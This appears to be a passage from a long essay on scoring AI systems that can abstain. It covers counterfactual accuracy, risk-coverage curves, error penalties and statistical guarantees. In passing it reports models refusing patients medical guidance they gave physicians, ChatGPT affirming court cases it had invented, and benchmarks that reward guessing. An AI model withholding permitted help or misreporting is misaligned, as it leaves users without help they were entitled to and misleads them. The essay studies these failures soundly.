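The proof also treats the prediction for each input as fixed, which may not be true of a chatbot. Suppose a model reasons well about a question in 60% of its attempts and is then right 95% of the time. In the other 40%, its reasoning is poor and it would be right only half the time, but it detects this and abstains. Anyone who asked the question repeatedly would see answers that were 95% accurate, but without abstaining, the model would be right 77% of the time. The input is the same in every attempt, so no information about it could correct the estimate.

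The other condition, positivity, requires every input to have at least some minimum chance of getting an answer. If A always declines claims about one family of drugs, its visible answers would be the same whether it would have been right about all of them or none of them, and asking again would not help. A fixed confidence threshold creates this problem for every claim on which A's confidence falls below it.

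### Estimating the score

When both conditions hold, there are two simple ways to estimate the counterfactual score. One is to predict how well the system would do on each declined claim from its results on similar answered ones, as we did to get 79.4%. The other is to give more weight to answers about the kinds of claims the system rarely answers. A answers 6% of claims about rare drugs, so each of those 30 answers stands for nearly 17 claims, while each of its 270 answers about common drugs stands for fewer than two. This method also gives 79.4%.

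Choe and colleagues combine the two methods in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimator. For each claim *x*, it calculates

*μ*(*x*) + [(1 − *R*) ÷ (1 − *π*(*x*))] × (*S* − *μ*(*x*))

and then averages the results over all claims. Here *μ*(*x*) is the predicted score on the claim, *π*(*x*) is the estimated probability that the system declines it, and *S* is the actual score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *R* is 1 if the system declined and 0 if it answered, so the correction after the plus sign disappears for declined claims.

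Suppose we wrongly predict that A is 80% accurate on rare drugs. The predictions alone would put its accuracy over the whole field at 89.4%. But A got only 18 of its 30 answers about rare drugs right, six fewer than the 24 we predicted. Each of those six represents nearly 17 claims, so the correction subtracts 100 right answers from the total and brings the estimate back to 79.4%. If instead the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the corrections would average zero. The estimator therefore works as long as either the predictions or the weights are right.

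Choe and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 2,000 points in each run and two classifiers that usually abstained near the boundary between two categories. One used a straight boundary, which was correct, and the other used a curved one. Without abstention, the straight-line classifier would have been right 86% of the time and the curved one 74%. On the points they answered, their accuracy was much closer, at 86% and 81%, because the curved classifier abstained on many points it would have got wrong. It still answered a larger share of the points, 62% against 55%.

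A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the classifiers should miss the true value in about 5% of runs. Over 1,000 runs, the doubly robust intervals missed it at about that rate when flexible machine-learning methods produced the predictions and weights. Intervals based on predictions alone missed it in 64% or 91% of runs, depending on the method. Intervals based on weighting alone missed it in 14% or 3% of runs and were about twice as wide. But when simple linear models produced both the predictions and the weights, the doubly robust intervals missed the true value every time, because neither the predictions nor the weights were accurate.

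The researchers then used 5,000 real images from CIFAR-100, where they could check the estimates against the hidden predictions. Their score also took account of the probability each classifier gave to each category. In one comparison, both classifiers made the same predictions, but one answered only when its confidence was at least 80% and the other when it was at least 50%. The stricter one scored 0.06 higher on the images it answered, and its coverage was 20 percentage points lower. Because the predictions were identical, the true difference in counterfactual score was zero, which fell within the estimated interval of −0.005 to 0.018. A comparison of two classifiers that abstained partly at random gave a similar result. When the predictions differed, the true difference was −0.029 and the estimated interval ran from −0.051 to −0.028.

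The success with fixed thresholds was partly luck. Those thresholds violate positivity, and Choe and colleagues explain that the estimate was accurate because the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and have similar hidden scores on them. In the simulations, the intervals became unreliable once the minimum chance of an answer fell below about 20%. The limit will vary between problems, but A's 6% chance of answering a claim about rare drugs is far below it. One more mistake among those 30 answers would lower the estimate for the whole field by nearly two percentage points.

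### Getting the evidence from the vendor

Choe and colleagues conclude that the positivity problem needs a policy solution. Regulators could require vendors to give evaluators a version of the system that reveals its hidden answer in at least an agreed share of the cases it would normally decline. Vendors would not have to disclose how the system works, but they could no longer use abstentions to hide its weaknesses. As a warning, the researchers cite a US investigation of 16 incidents in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver moments before a crash.

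Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, object that random abstention is impractical for systems that pass difficult cases to a human expert. If evaluators can see the model's predictions for the cases it passed to the expert, they can compare them with the expert's. If they cannot, and the system uses a fixed threshold to decide which cases to pass, they can compare the model's results just on one side of the threshold with the expert's just on the other.

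This comparison assumes that cases very close to the threshold are alike. If we made the same assumption about A, we could use its accuracy on claims it only just answered to estimate its accuracy on claims it only just declined. We would still know nothing about its accuracy on claims for which its confidence was very low, and these could be most of the 700.

### The case for judging a source only by what it asserts

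Some philosophers and AI researchers would say that users are not entitled to know these hidden answers. On this view, a source is responsible for what it asserts, and it does its job well when it stays silent about what it does not know. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose such a standard in *Truthful AI*. They call an AI system truthful, in a narrow sense, if it avoids stating falsehoods, especially ones it should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. The standard would almost never require a system to reveal anything.

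They prefer this to a broader standard that would also require a system to be informative, well calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge. They want AI systems to have these qualities, but consider them too vague to enforce. Judging whether a statement is false is easier than judging whether a system has been forthcoming enough.

The narrow standard suits a user who is deciding whether to believe an answer. On average, 5% of A's assertions are wrong, however many other claims A has declined, compared with 15% of B's. A pharmacist who has A's answer about a common pair of drugs gains nothing by learning that A would have been very unreliable on some other pair.

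Evans and colleagues recognise that a system that says nothing trivially passes their test. In a note, they propose that a system should aim both to state only what is true and to state any truth it is asked about. They compare these aims to soundness and completeness in logic. The second aim concerns users who are counting on an answer, whom the narrow standard does not help.

It is also hard to credit a source for abstaining well without knowing which answers it withheld. In 2017, Condessa and colleagues proposed a score that counts an abstention as a success if the hidden prediction was wrong. Choe and colleagues illustrate a problem with this score by comparing two classifiers. Both answer every case in one half of a field correctly and decline 80% of the cases in the other half. If they answered every case in that harder half, the stronger classifier would be right 80% of the time and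 the weaker one 60%. The weaker classifier gets the higher score, 0.72 against 0.66, because it withholds more wrong predictions, even though the stronger one is more accurate both on the cases it answers and over the whole field.

This score is useful to developers who want to know whether a system abstains needlessly. But users can see only that A declined 700 claims. To conclude that A was right to abstain, they would have to infer that it would have been wrong about those claims, and its accuracy on the other 300 gives them no basis for that.

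### The case for breadth and known limits

In *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, Thomas Grundmann takes it as obvious that reliability is not enough for expertise. Someone who is reliable about a subject only because they suspend judgment on nearly everything in it is clearly not an expert. Grundmann therefore requires objectual competence, which is the ability to form many beliefs about a domain in a reliable way and so combines reliability with what Goldman calls power. Like Goldman, he requires experts to be better than most people and also good enough in absolute terms.

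The argument clearly rules out a system that answers one easy question and declines the rest. A is harder to judge. It surpasses the typical person we imagined earlier, but Grundmann does not say how much competence is enough in absolute terms.

Grundmann also connects expertise with deference. Treating someone as an authority on a domain means deferring to any of their judgments in it, whatever other reasons one has. The authority need not have a judgment about everything, but the judgments must be good throughout the domain, because the person deferring does not pick and choose among them. A is 95% accurate on average, but A's answers about rare drugs are wrong 40% of the time, so deferring to those answers would be a mistake. Even users who only want to believe the answers they receive therefore need more than high average accuracy.

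An expert may be unable to help someone who needs an answer. Grundmann imagines someone who can no longer speak or write after a stroke but still thinks clearly and remains an expert. In another of his examples, Max is not an expert and knows no advanced mathematics, but he can always ask a friend who is a famous mathematician. Anyone who needs an answer could reasonably count on getting one from Max, at least while the friend is available.

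The stroke example also makes it harder to interpret A's silences. If A has formed correct judgments about most of the 700 claims and a company filter withholds them, it could be a very broad expert that seldom answers. If A has no view about them, its competence is narrow. The two cases differ in answers we don't see, which is the missing-data problem again. A track record, one of the signs of expertise that Grundmann discusses, cannot distinguish them if it includes only the questions A answered.

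In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that when an AI system outperforms its users, they should treat its verdict as a strong reason and weigh it with the others they have. He rejects what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that the verdict should replace the user's own reasons entirely. The argument for preemptionism is that mixing in the judgment of a less reliable person is likely to make the result worse. Lange disagrees partly because AI systems can overlook things the user knows, and partly because their mistakes are hard to spot.

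Lange recommends deferring by default to a system with an established advantage. He makes exceptions when the claim lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or when the user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider. He concludes that few current systems qualify for default deference, although some that read medical images come close.

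This is mainly advice about believing an answer, since users have no answer to defer to when a system declines. But to apply the exception about validated domains, users have to know where the system's competence ends. They could easily mistake a test of A with 270 answers about common drugs and 30 about rare ones for a validation of the whole field.

Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone both able and prepared to help people reach their goals in the domain. A answers only 300 of our 1,000 claims. It might be able to help with more, but it is not prepared to. A pharmacist who relies on A therefore has to stay competent to judge the other 700, which may include the hardest. This makes Lange's worry that experts will lose their skills by deferring to AI serious in A's case.

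Abstention can also answer one of Lange's objections to deference. He says that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, so users don't get the signs that would make them suspicious of a human adviser. A's "I don't know" is such a sign, provided that A tends to give it where it would have been wrong. If A abstained at random, users couldn't learn from its abstentions where to be careful.

Karnatak and colleagues argue that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case, so they treat recognising those limits as a separate requirement. They hold that people are justified in relying on a system only if it communicates its limits, lets users inspect and challenge its answers, and takes account of what different users know and need. Doing well on one of these conditions cannot make up for failing another.

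They call the first condition epistemic humility, and it requires more than occasional abstention. The system should indicate whether an answer is well supported, uncertain or outside its scope, and what the user should do about it. It should also stick to its warnings when questioned. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, lawyers submitted a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it said they were.

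High accuracy is weak evidence that a system will abstain when it should. *AbstentionBench* found in 2025 that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at abstaining on unanswerable questions. On questions about events after the models' training, more accurate models tended to be worse at abstaining.

Karnatak and colleagues ask whether a particular user is justified in relying on a particular output, so their conditions apply most directly to believing an answer. They also extend these conditions to refusals. They discuss IatroBench, a test in which six leading models responded to 60 medical scenarios. For 22 of these, the test presented the same clinical facts both as a patient's question and as a physician's. The five models compared gave the physician more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient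 with the same problem was told to see a professional.

The model's refusal to answer the patient looked like a gap in its knowledge, but its reply to the psychiatrist showed that it had the answer. Rewording the question revealed what the model had withheld, and Choe and colleagues want vendors to supply this kind of evidence. The comparison also shows why a single coverage figure can mislead people who are counting on an answer. If a hospital measured coverage with its physicians' questions, patients who used the same model at home would get less help than the figure suggested.

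## How can one score combine right, wrong and withheld answers?

A is more accurate on the questions it answers, but B answers more of them, so a buyer choosing between them has to weigh accuracy against coverage. C. K. Chow studied this trade-off in character-recognition machines in 1957, and in 1970 he described how the error rate depends on how many doubtful cases a machine may reject. Researchers now call the subject selective classification or selective prediction.

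### Risk-coverage curves

The usual picture of the trade-off is the risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) credits it to work that Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener published in 2010. To draw the curve, we need an answer to every question and the system's confidence in each one. We sort the answers from most to least confident and set the confidence threshold so that only the first answer gets through. Then we lower the threshold one answer at a time, and at each step plot the selective risk (the share of the answers given that are wrong) against coverage.

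Suppose that B's developers recorded its confidence in each of its 1,000 verdicts and found the following pattern.

| Verdicts B gives | Coverage | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 most confident | 30% | 9 | 3% |
| The 600 most confident | 60% | 42 | 7% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 150 | 15% |

A appears on the same graph as a single point, at 30% coverage and 5% risk, because we don't know its confidence in the claims it declined. In this example B's curve passes below that point, so a more cautious B would beat A at 30% coverage. If B's confidence were instead unrelated to whether it is right, its selective risk would stay at about 15% however many verdicts it withheld, and A would be better at that coverage. B's overall totals are the same in both cases.

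### The area under the curve

Two curves often cross, so researchers usually summarise each by the area under it, with a smaller area being better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the calculation for a finite test, which averages the selective risk of the single most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on up to the whole set.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives far too much weight to confident errors. They demonstrate the problem with 20 predictions. The smaller example below also shows it, using three systems that each answer ten questions. "Ranking quality" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than random.

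| Positions of the wrong answers, from most to least confident | Accuracy | Ranking quality | Area using selective risk | Area using joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 80% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| 5th and 6th | 80% | 50% | 0.149 | 0.11 |
| 4th, 5th and 6th | 70% | 43% | 0.259 | 0.18 |

The first two systems are equally accurate and equally good at ranking, yet the first has twice the area under selective risk. The third system is worse than the first in both respects, yet its area is smaller, and therefore better. This happens because a wrong answer ranked first makes the selective risk 100% at the first step, 50% at the second and 33% at the third, and the area is an average that includes all of these values.

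Zhou and colleagues derive the exact weight of each error in a very large test. An error counts −ln(1 − *G*) times, where *G* is the share of answers in which the system was no more confident than in the wrong one. The weights average one. An error at median confidence counts 0.69 times, and one at the 99th percentile of confidence counts 4.6 times.

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalized risk, or the joint error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions asked. This equals coverage times selective risk. A's joint error rate is 15 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5%, and B's is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15%. The last column of the table averages this rate over the same ten steps. By this average, the first two systems now tie and the third comes last.

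Confident errors still count for more in the new area, because they are accepted at more thresholds, but their weight rises in proportion to *G*. An error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as one of median confidence. The new area is half the probability that, on two questions drawn at random from a large test, the system gets both wrong, or gets one wrong and is more confident in that answer than in its correct answer to the other.

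Traub and colleagues ranked 13 methods of measuring confidence on six sets of images, and the choice of area changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, the older area gave a better score to a method that was worse in both accuracy and confidence ranking. The better method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones were enough to give it the worse score, and those were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. That is a good reason to distrust the older area when the answer key contains mistakes. If the key is sound, a heavy penalty for confident errors could be what a cautious user wants, although the logarithm is an odd way to set its size.

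They still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, for example to tell a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. The joint error rate suits someone assessing the system before knowing which cases it will accept. This is close to the difference between believing an answer and planning to rely on a system.

An area can also hide a difference that matters at one threshold. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on selective prediction for rare diseases, compares two confidence measures taken from the same predictor. In one test, one measure did better over the whole curve, but the other was 8.2 percentage points better at the one setting that mattered, though neither gap was conclusive. The paper also notes that when two systems have equal accuracy, the area proposed by Traub and colleagues always orders them the same way as ranking quality does, so it can't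 serve as independent confirmation. Traub and colleagues suggest using only part of the area when some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant.

Neither kind of risk can usefully rank a system that never answers. Its joint error rate is zero, the best possible, and its selective risk is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. A score that can compare A, B and a system that never answers has to give credit for right answers as well as subtract points for wrong ones.

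### A score with a price for errors

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a score of this kind. It depends on a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t* and an abstention earns nothing. If the system's probability of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

*p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t*

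so it should answer when *p* is above *t* and abstain when it is below. Chow's 1970 paper already contained an optimal rule of this form.

If a system gives *C* right and *E* wrong answers to *N* questions, its average score is

*U* = [(1 − *t*)*C* − *tE*] ÷ *N*

The top line equals *C* − *t*(*C* + *E*), or right answers minus *t* for every answer given. Dividing by *N* and taking out coverage, which is (*C* + *E*) ÷ *N*, leaves

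*U* = coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*)

The part in brackets is accuracy on answered questions minus the threshold *t*. A system therefore scores better than it would by abstaining on every question only if this accuracy exceeds *t*, and coverage multiplies the gain or the loss.

The threshold *t* also sets the penalty for a wrong answer, which cancels *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) right ones. At a threshold of 0.75, each error cancels three right answers.

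| Threshold | Right answers cancelled by one error | System A | System B | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.285 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.015 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 24 | −0.003 | −0.11 | 0 |

At a threshold of zero, the score equals overall accuracy. As the threshold approaches 1, the score approaches the negative of the joint error rate. B scores higher at a threshold of 0.75, the two tie at about 0.81, and A scores higher at 0.9. Above 0.95, a user would do better using neither.

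B gives 700 more verdicts than A, with 565 more right and 135 more wrong. The two systems tie when the threshold is 565 ÷ 700, or about 81%, and B's extra verdicts are worth having if the threshold is lower. B is therefore better as long as one wrong verdict does less harm than about 4.2 right ones do good. Patrizio compared reliability and productivity but didn't specify how many right verdicts offset a wrong one, and we can't rank A and B without that number.

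Some systems can be compared without setting a penalty for wrong answers. Terven and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, a separate component trained to judge which of its answers to release, and compared this with a filter based on the model's own confidence. On trivia questions, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The share of all questions answered correctly rose from about 16% to 26%, while the share answered wrongly stayed at about 4.5%, so the new component scores higher whatever the penalty. On a second set of questions, it again beat the filter but scored lower than answering nothing would have, because it answered too many questions that it got wrong.

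Papers report the same score on different scales. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), and another in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. At a threshold of 0.75, A's score of 0.06 would become 0.24 on the first of these scales and 0.81 on the second. A system that always abstained would score 0, 0 and 0.75 on the three scales, in the same order. All three rank systems identically at a given threshold, but 0.81 looks much better than 0.06, and readers can see how little A has gained only by comparing its score with that of a system that always abstains.

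The scores in the table also assume that A and B can't change how cautious they are. A fair comparison lets each system adjust its caution to the threshold before it is scored. Suppose B's confidence followed the pattern in the first table. At a threshold of 0.9, B would score 0.30 × (0.97 − 0.9), or 0.021, if it gave only its 300 most confident verdicts, which is higher than A's 0.015. At 0.75, its best score would be 0.108, from giving 600 verdicts.

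### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most tests of language models grade answers only as right or wrong and deduct nothing for an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right, while an abstention always scores zero.

Of the ten evaluations the researchers examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. WildBench uses a language model to grade replies out of ten. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could easily score below an invented answer.

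The researchers' main example compares o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. This run was separate from the one in OpenAI's announcement, and its figures differ somewhat. They first asked the 4,326 questions without saying how they would grade the replies, then asked them again with an instruction never to abstain.

| Condition | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading not mentioned | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
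| Grading not mentioned | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told never to abstain | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told never to abstain | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first condition, o4-mini's overall accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher, but its error rate is 56 points higher, so it gives about 12 extra wrong answers for each extra right one. On the threshold score, o4-mini ranks higher only if *t* is below about 0.08, so almost any penalty for errors reverses the ranking. B's advantage over A holds under much larger penalties because B's extra verdicts are mostly right.

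GPT-5-mini is the more accurate model in the second condition, so its lower accuracy in the first came from caution and not from knowing less. In the second condition, it answered an additional 62% (approximately) of the questions but gained only 5.8 percentage points of accuracy. If its other answers were equally good in both conditions, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Abstaining on them was therefore sensible by almost any standard except plain accuracy.

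According to Kalai and colleagues, such scores misdescribe finished models and also influence how models are developed. Developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods, so a habit of guessing that raises the score will tend to survive. This incentive is real, but it is harder to say how much of today's hallucination it explains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers evidently consider more than accuracy.

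Better models would reduce the problem but not remove it. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions cannot be answered, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Any model, however weak, can avoid hallucinations if it abstains often enough.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some human exams do it. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should also state its penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Another might offer 75% credit for abstaining. The same questions can then test a model under several scoring rules, and guessing does not count as a fault when wrong answers carry no penalty.

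To see which scores would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations, the researchers tried a simple remedy on four models released in 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. This resembles List's unanimity rule with two members, except that both members are copies of one model. The table gives each score before and after the remedy. "Penalty 1" means that each wrong answer cancels one right answer.

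| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Penalty 1, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

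The remedy lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who cared about that figure would reject it. It improved every model's result under the other three scores. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy also rose nine points just from telling it not to abstain, so ordinary grading had been penalizing its caution.

The results support penalising wrong answers more clearly than they support telling the model the penalty. The remedy already looks good in the second column of scores, which uses a penalty the models weren't told about. The accuracy gain when the rule was stated doesn't quite measure the same remedy, because abstaining made no sense at a penalty of zero and the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. An open rubric does add a definite standard of good behaviour. Without one, guessing at 60% confidence might be reckless, or it might be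 reasonable if the model treated the task as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

Without the remedy, all four models scored lower at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by abstaining on every question, even though the prompt stated the penalty. Whether models follow a stated penalty is a separate question from whether the penalty is a good way to score them.

### When users disagree about the price

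No single penalty for wrong answers suits every user. Kalai and colleagues agree that the harm from a mistake depends on context, and contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry. If a score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, answering improves the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% confident, and that threshold is the same for both mistakes. Open rubrics avoid judging how serious each error is, because the test instructions state the penalty and the model is expected to act on it. But Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could do well on every open rubric and still misjudge how careful to be when a pharmacist asks a question without giving one.

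Averaging over all thresholds looks like a way to avoid the choice. For an answer given with confidence *p*, let *y* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system would release this answer at every threshold below *p*, earning *y* − *t* each time, so its average over thresholds from 0 to 1 is

*py* − *p*²/2 = ½[*y* − (*y* − *p*)²]

An answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.495 if it is right and loses 0.405 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probability estimates. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Moon notes that all such rules are in effect mixtures of threshold scores, with different weights on different thresholds.

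Averaging over all thresholds therefore still sets a penalty for wrong answers. If A and B can't adjust their caution, their averages are 0.135 and 0.35, the same as their scores at a threshold of 0.5. The average would lead a hospital that needs a threshold of 0.9 to think B is much better, although A scores higher at that threshold.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a separate penalty for failure on each question. A model should answer half of the test's 15,000 questions and decline the other half, for example because the information is incomplete. Language models judged four questions at a time, picking the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. A statistical model turned these choices into a penalty for each question, and people checked a selection.

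They also charge for needless abstentions, because a user who gets no answer has to go elsewhere. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *L* and a needless abstention costs *R*, then answering is at least as good as abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* ≥ −*R*, or *p* ≥ (*L* − *R*) ÷ (1 + *L*)

When *R* is 0 and *L* is 3, this gives the usual threshold of 75%. Raising *R* to 2, the value used for the main results, lowers the threshold to 25%. When *L* is 9, the same change lowers it from 90% to 70%.

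The 20 models rank quite differently on this test than they do by accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most answerable questions correctly, at 75%, but Gemini 3.6 Flash got the highest overall score, at 62%. Gemini declined 92% of the questions it should have declined, against 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and made fewer of the heavily penalized errors. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on the answerable questions for all four models tested, but they also answered more of the questions they should have declined, and the overall score did not consistently improve.

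Half of the test rewards declining to answer, which favours cautious models more than most real workloads would. Language models also estimated the penalties for wrong answers, and each question has only one penalty. A wrong dose could be harmless in a student's exercise and disastrous on a ward, even if the question is worded the same way. Setting a separate penalty for each question is better than using one for the whole test, but it doesn't account for how the harm from an error differs between users.

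The choice between A and B depends heavily on the penalty for abstaining, since every claim in our field has an answer. With no penalty for abstaining, A is better if the penalty for an error is more than about 4.2 times the value of a right answer. That threshold rises to 9.4 if the penalty for abstaining equals the value of a right answer, and to 14.6 if it is twice that value. A pharmacist can set the penalty for abstaining close to zero with a good reference book to hand, but not if an abstention means sending the patient home without the medicine.

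Each pharmacist can work out their own score if the developer publishes the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers. They cannot do this from a single combined score, even if they know which threshold it used, because many different sets of counts produce the same score. If the system can be made more or less cautious, they also need the counts at several settings, as in the table for B.

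## How firmly can a low error rate be established and promised?

A test covers only a sample of the questions users might ask, so its counts only estimate a system's true rates. The comparisons of A and B so far have ignored this. A second test of A, with new questions from the same field, would probably produce slightly more or fewer than 15 errors in 300 answers.

### How much a test can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. The figures below use the Clopper–Pearson method, which is standard for such counts. They assume that the test questions are a random sample of the ones users will ask.

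| Answers tested | Errors | Observed selective risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, all answers | 15 of 300 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| A, common drugs | 3 of 270 | 1.1% | 0.2% to 3.2% |
| A, rare drugs | 12 of 30 | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| B, all answers | 150 of 1,000 | 15% | 13% to 17% |

The intervals for A and B are far apart, so luck is a poor explanation for A's lower selective risk. We know much less about A's error rate on rare drugs, because A answered so few questions about them.

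If A gives 300 test answers without an error, this shows with 95% confidence only that its true selective risk is below about 1%. At a risk of 1%, A would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 3 divided by the number of error-free answers.

To show that the risk is below 0.1%, A would need about 3,000 error-free answers. At 30% coverage, that means asking 10,000 questions. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4,700 answers, or nearly 16,000 questions. The test could also easily fail a system that meets the limit. If A's true risk were 0.05%, half the permitted rate, A would have only a 22% chance of giving 3,000 right answers in a row. The answer key would also have to be extremely accurate, since a few mistakes in it could change the result.

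Showing a low joint error rate, which counts errors per question asked, takes less testing than showing a low error rate among the answers given. If A made no errors on 3,000 questions, we could conclude that its joint error rate was below 0.1%, even though it would have answered only about 900 of them.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

If developers try many confidence thresholds and keep the one that looks best, its results will probably be partly due to luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) was an early demonstration that a neural network's error rate can be guaranteed despite this problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with a probability of 99.9%, while answering almost 60% of the test images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the classifier's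 top five guesses.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple method of this type for language models:

1. Choose a maximum selective risk and a short list of candidate thresholds.
2. Run the model on held-out questions with known answers. Record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right.
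3. For each threshold, count the answers it would release and the errors among them, and calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk.
4. Keep the thresholds whose bound is no higher than the maximum, and use the one that releases the most answers. If none qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The bounds must account for the number of thresholds, because each extra threshold is another chance of a lucky result. Suppose B's developers want a selective risk of at most 10% and accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. With three thresholds, each bound can have only a 5% ÷ 3, or about 1.7%, chance of failing. If the thresholds release 300, 600 and 1,000 verdicts, with the errors we assumed earlier for B, the bounds are as follows.

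| Verdicts released | Observed selective risk | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| 600 | 7% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 17.6% | 19.5% |

The developers can release 600 verdicts in 1,000 with the Clopper–Pearson bound, but none on the same data with the Hoeffding bound, a simpler formula that is usually more cautious. They could not promise a risk of 5% with either bound, even though the observed risk at the strictest threshold is 3%. A test twice as large with the same error rates would bring the first Clopper–Pearson bound just under 5%.

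Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm tries every confidence value in the data as a threshold but leaves out the adjustment for the number of thresholds. Their theorem does not cover that version, so developers who copied it would not have the stated guarantee. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, validly avoids the adjustment by starting at the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first failure.

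### Conformal methods

Many recent guarantees build on conformal prediction, which originally produced sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of error, but its standard theorem requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold changes. The joint error rate meets this requirement because releasing more answers never reduces the number of wrong ones, but selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, can fall when the next answer released is right. The standard theorem therefore does not directly apply to selective risk, as *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out.

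*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier method for choosing a threshold does not guarantee its target error rate. The method chooses the loosest threshold at which a running score on the held-out data is low enough. With a target of 20%, each wrong answer adds 0.8 to the score and each right answer subtracts 0.2. The paper constructs a case with 25 held-out questions in which the method's true error rate is 20.8%, slightly above the target.

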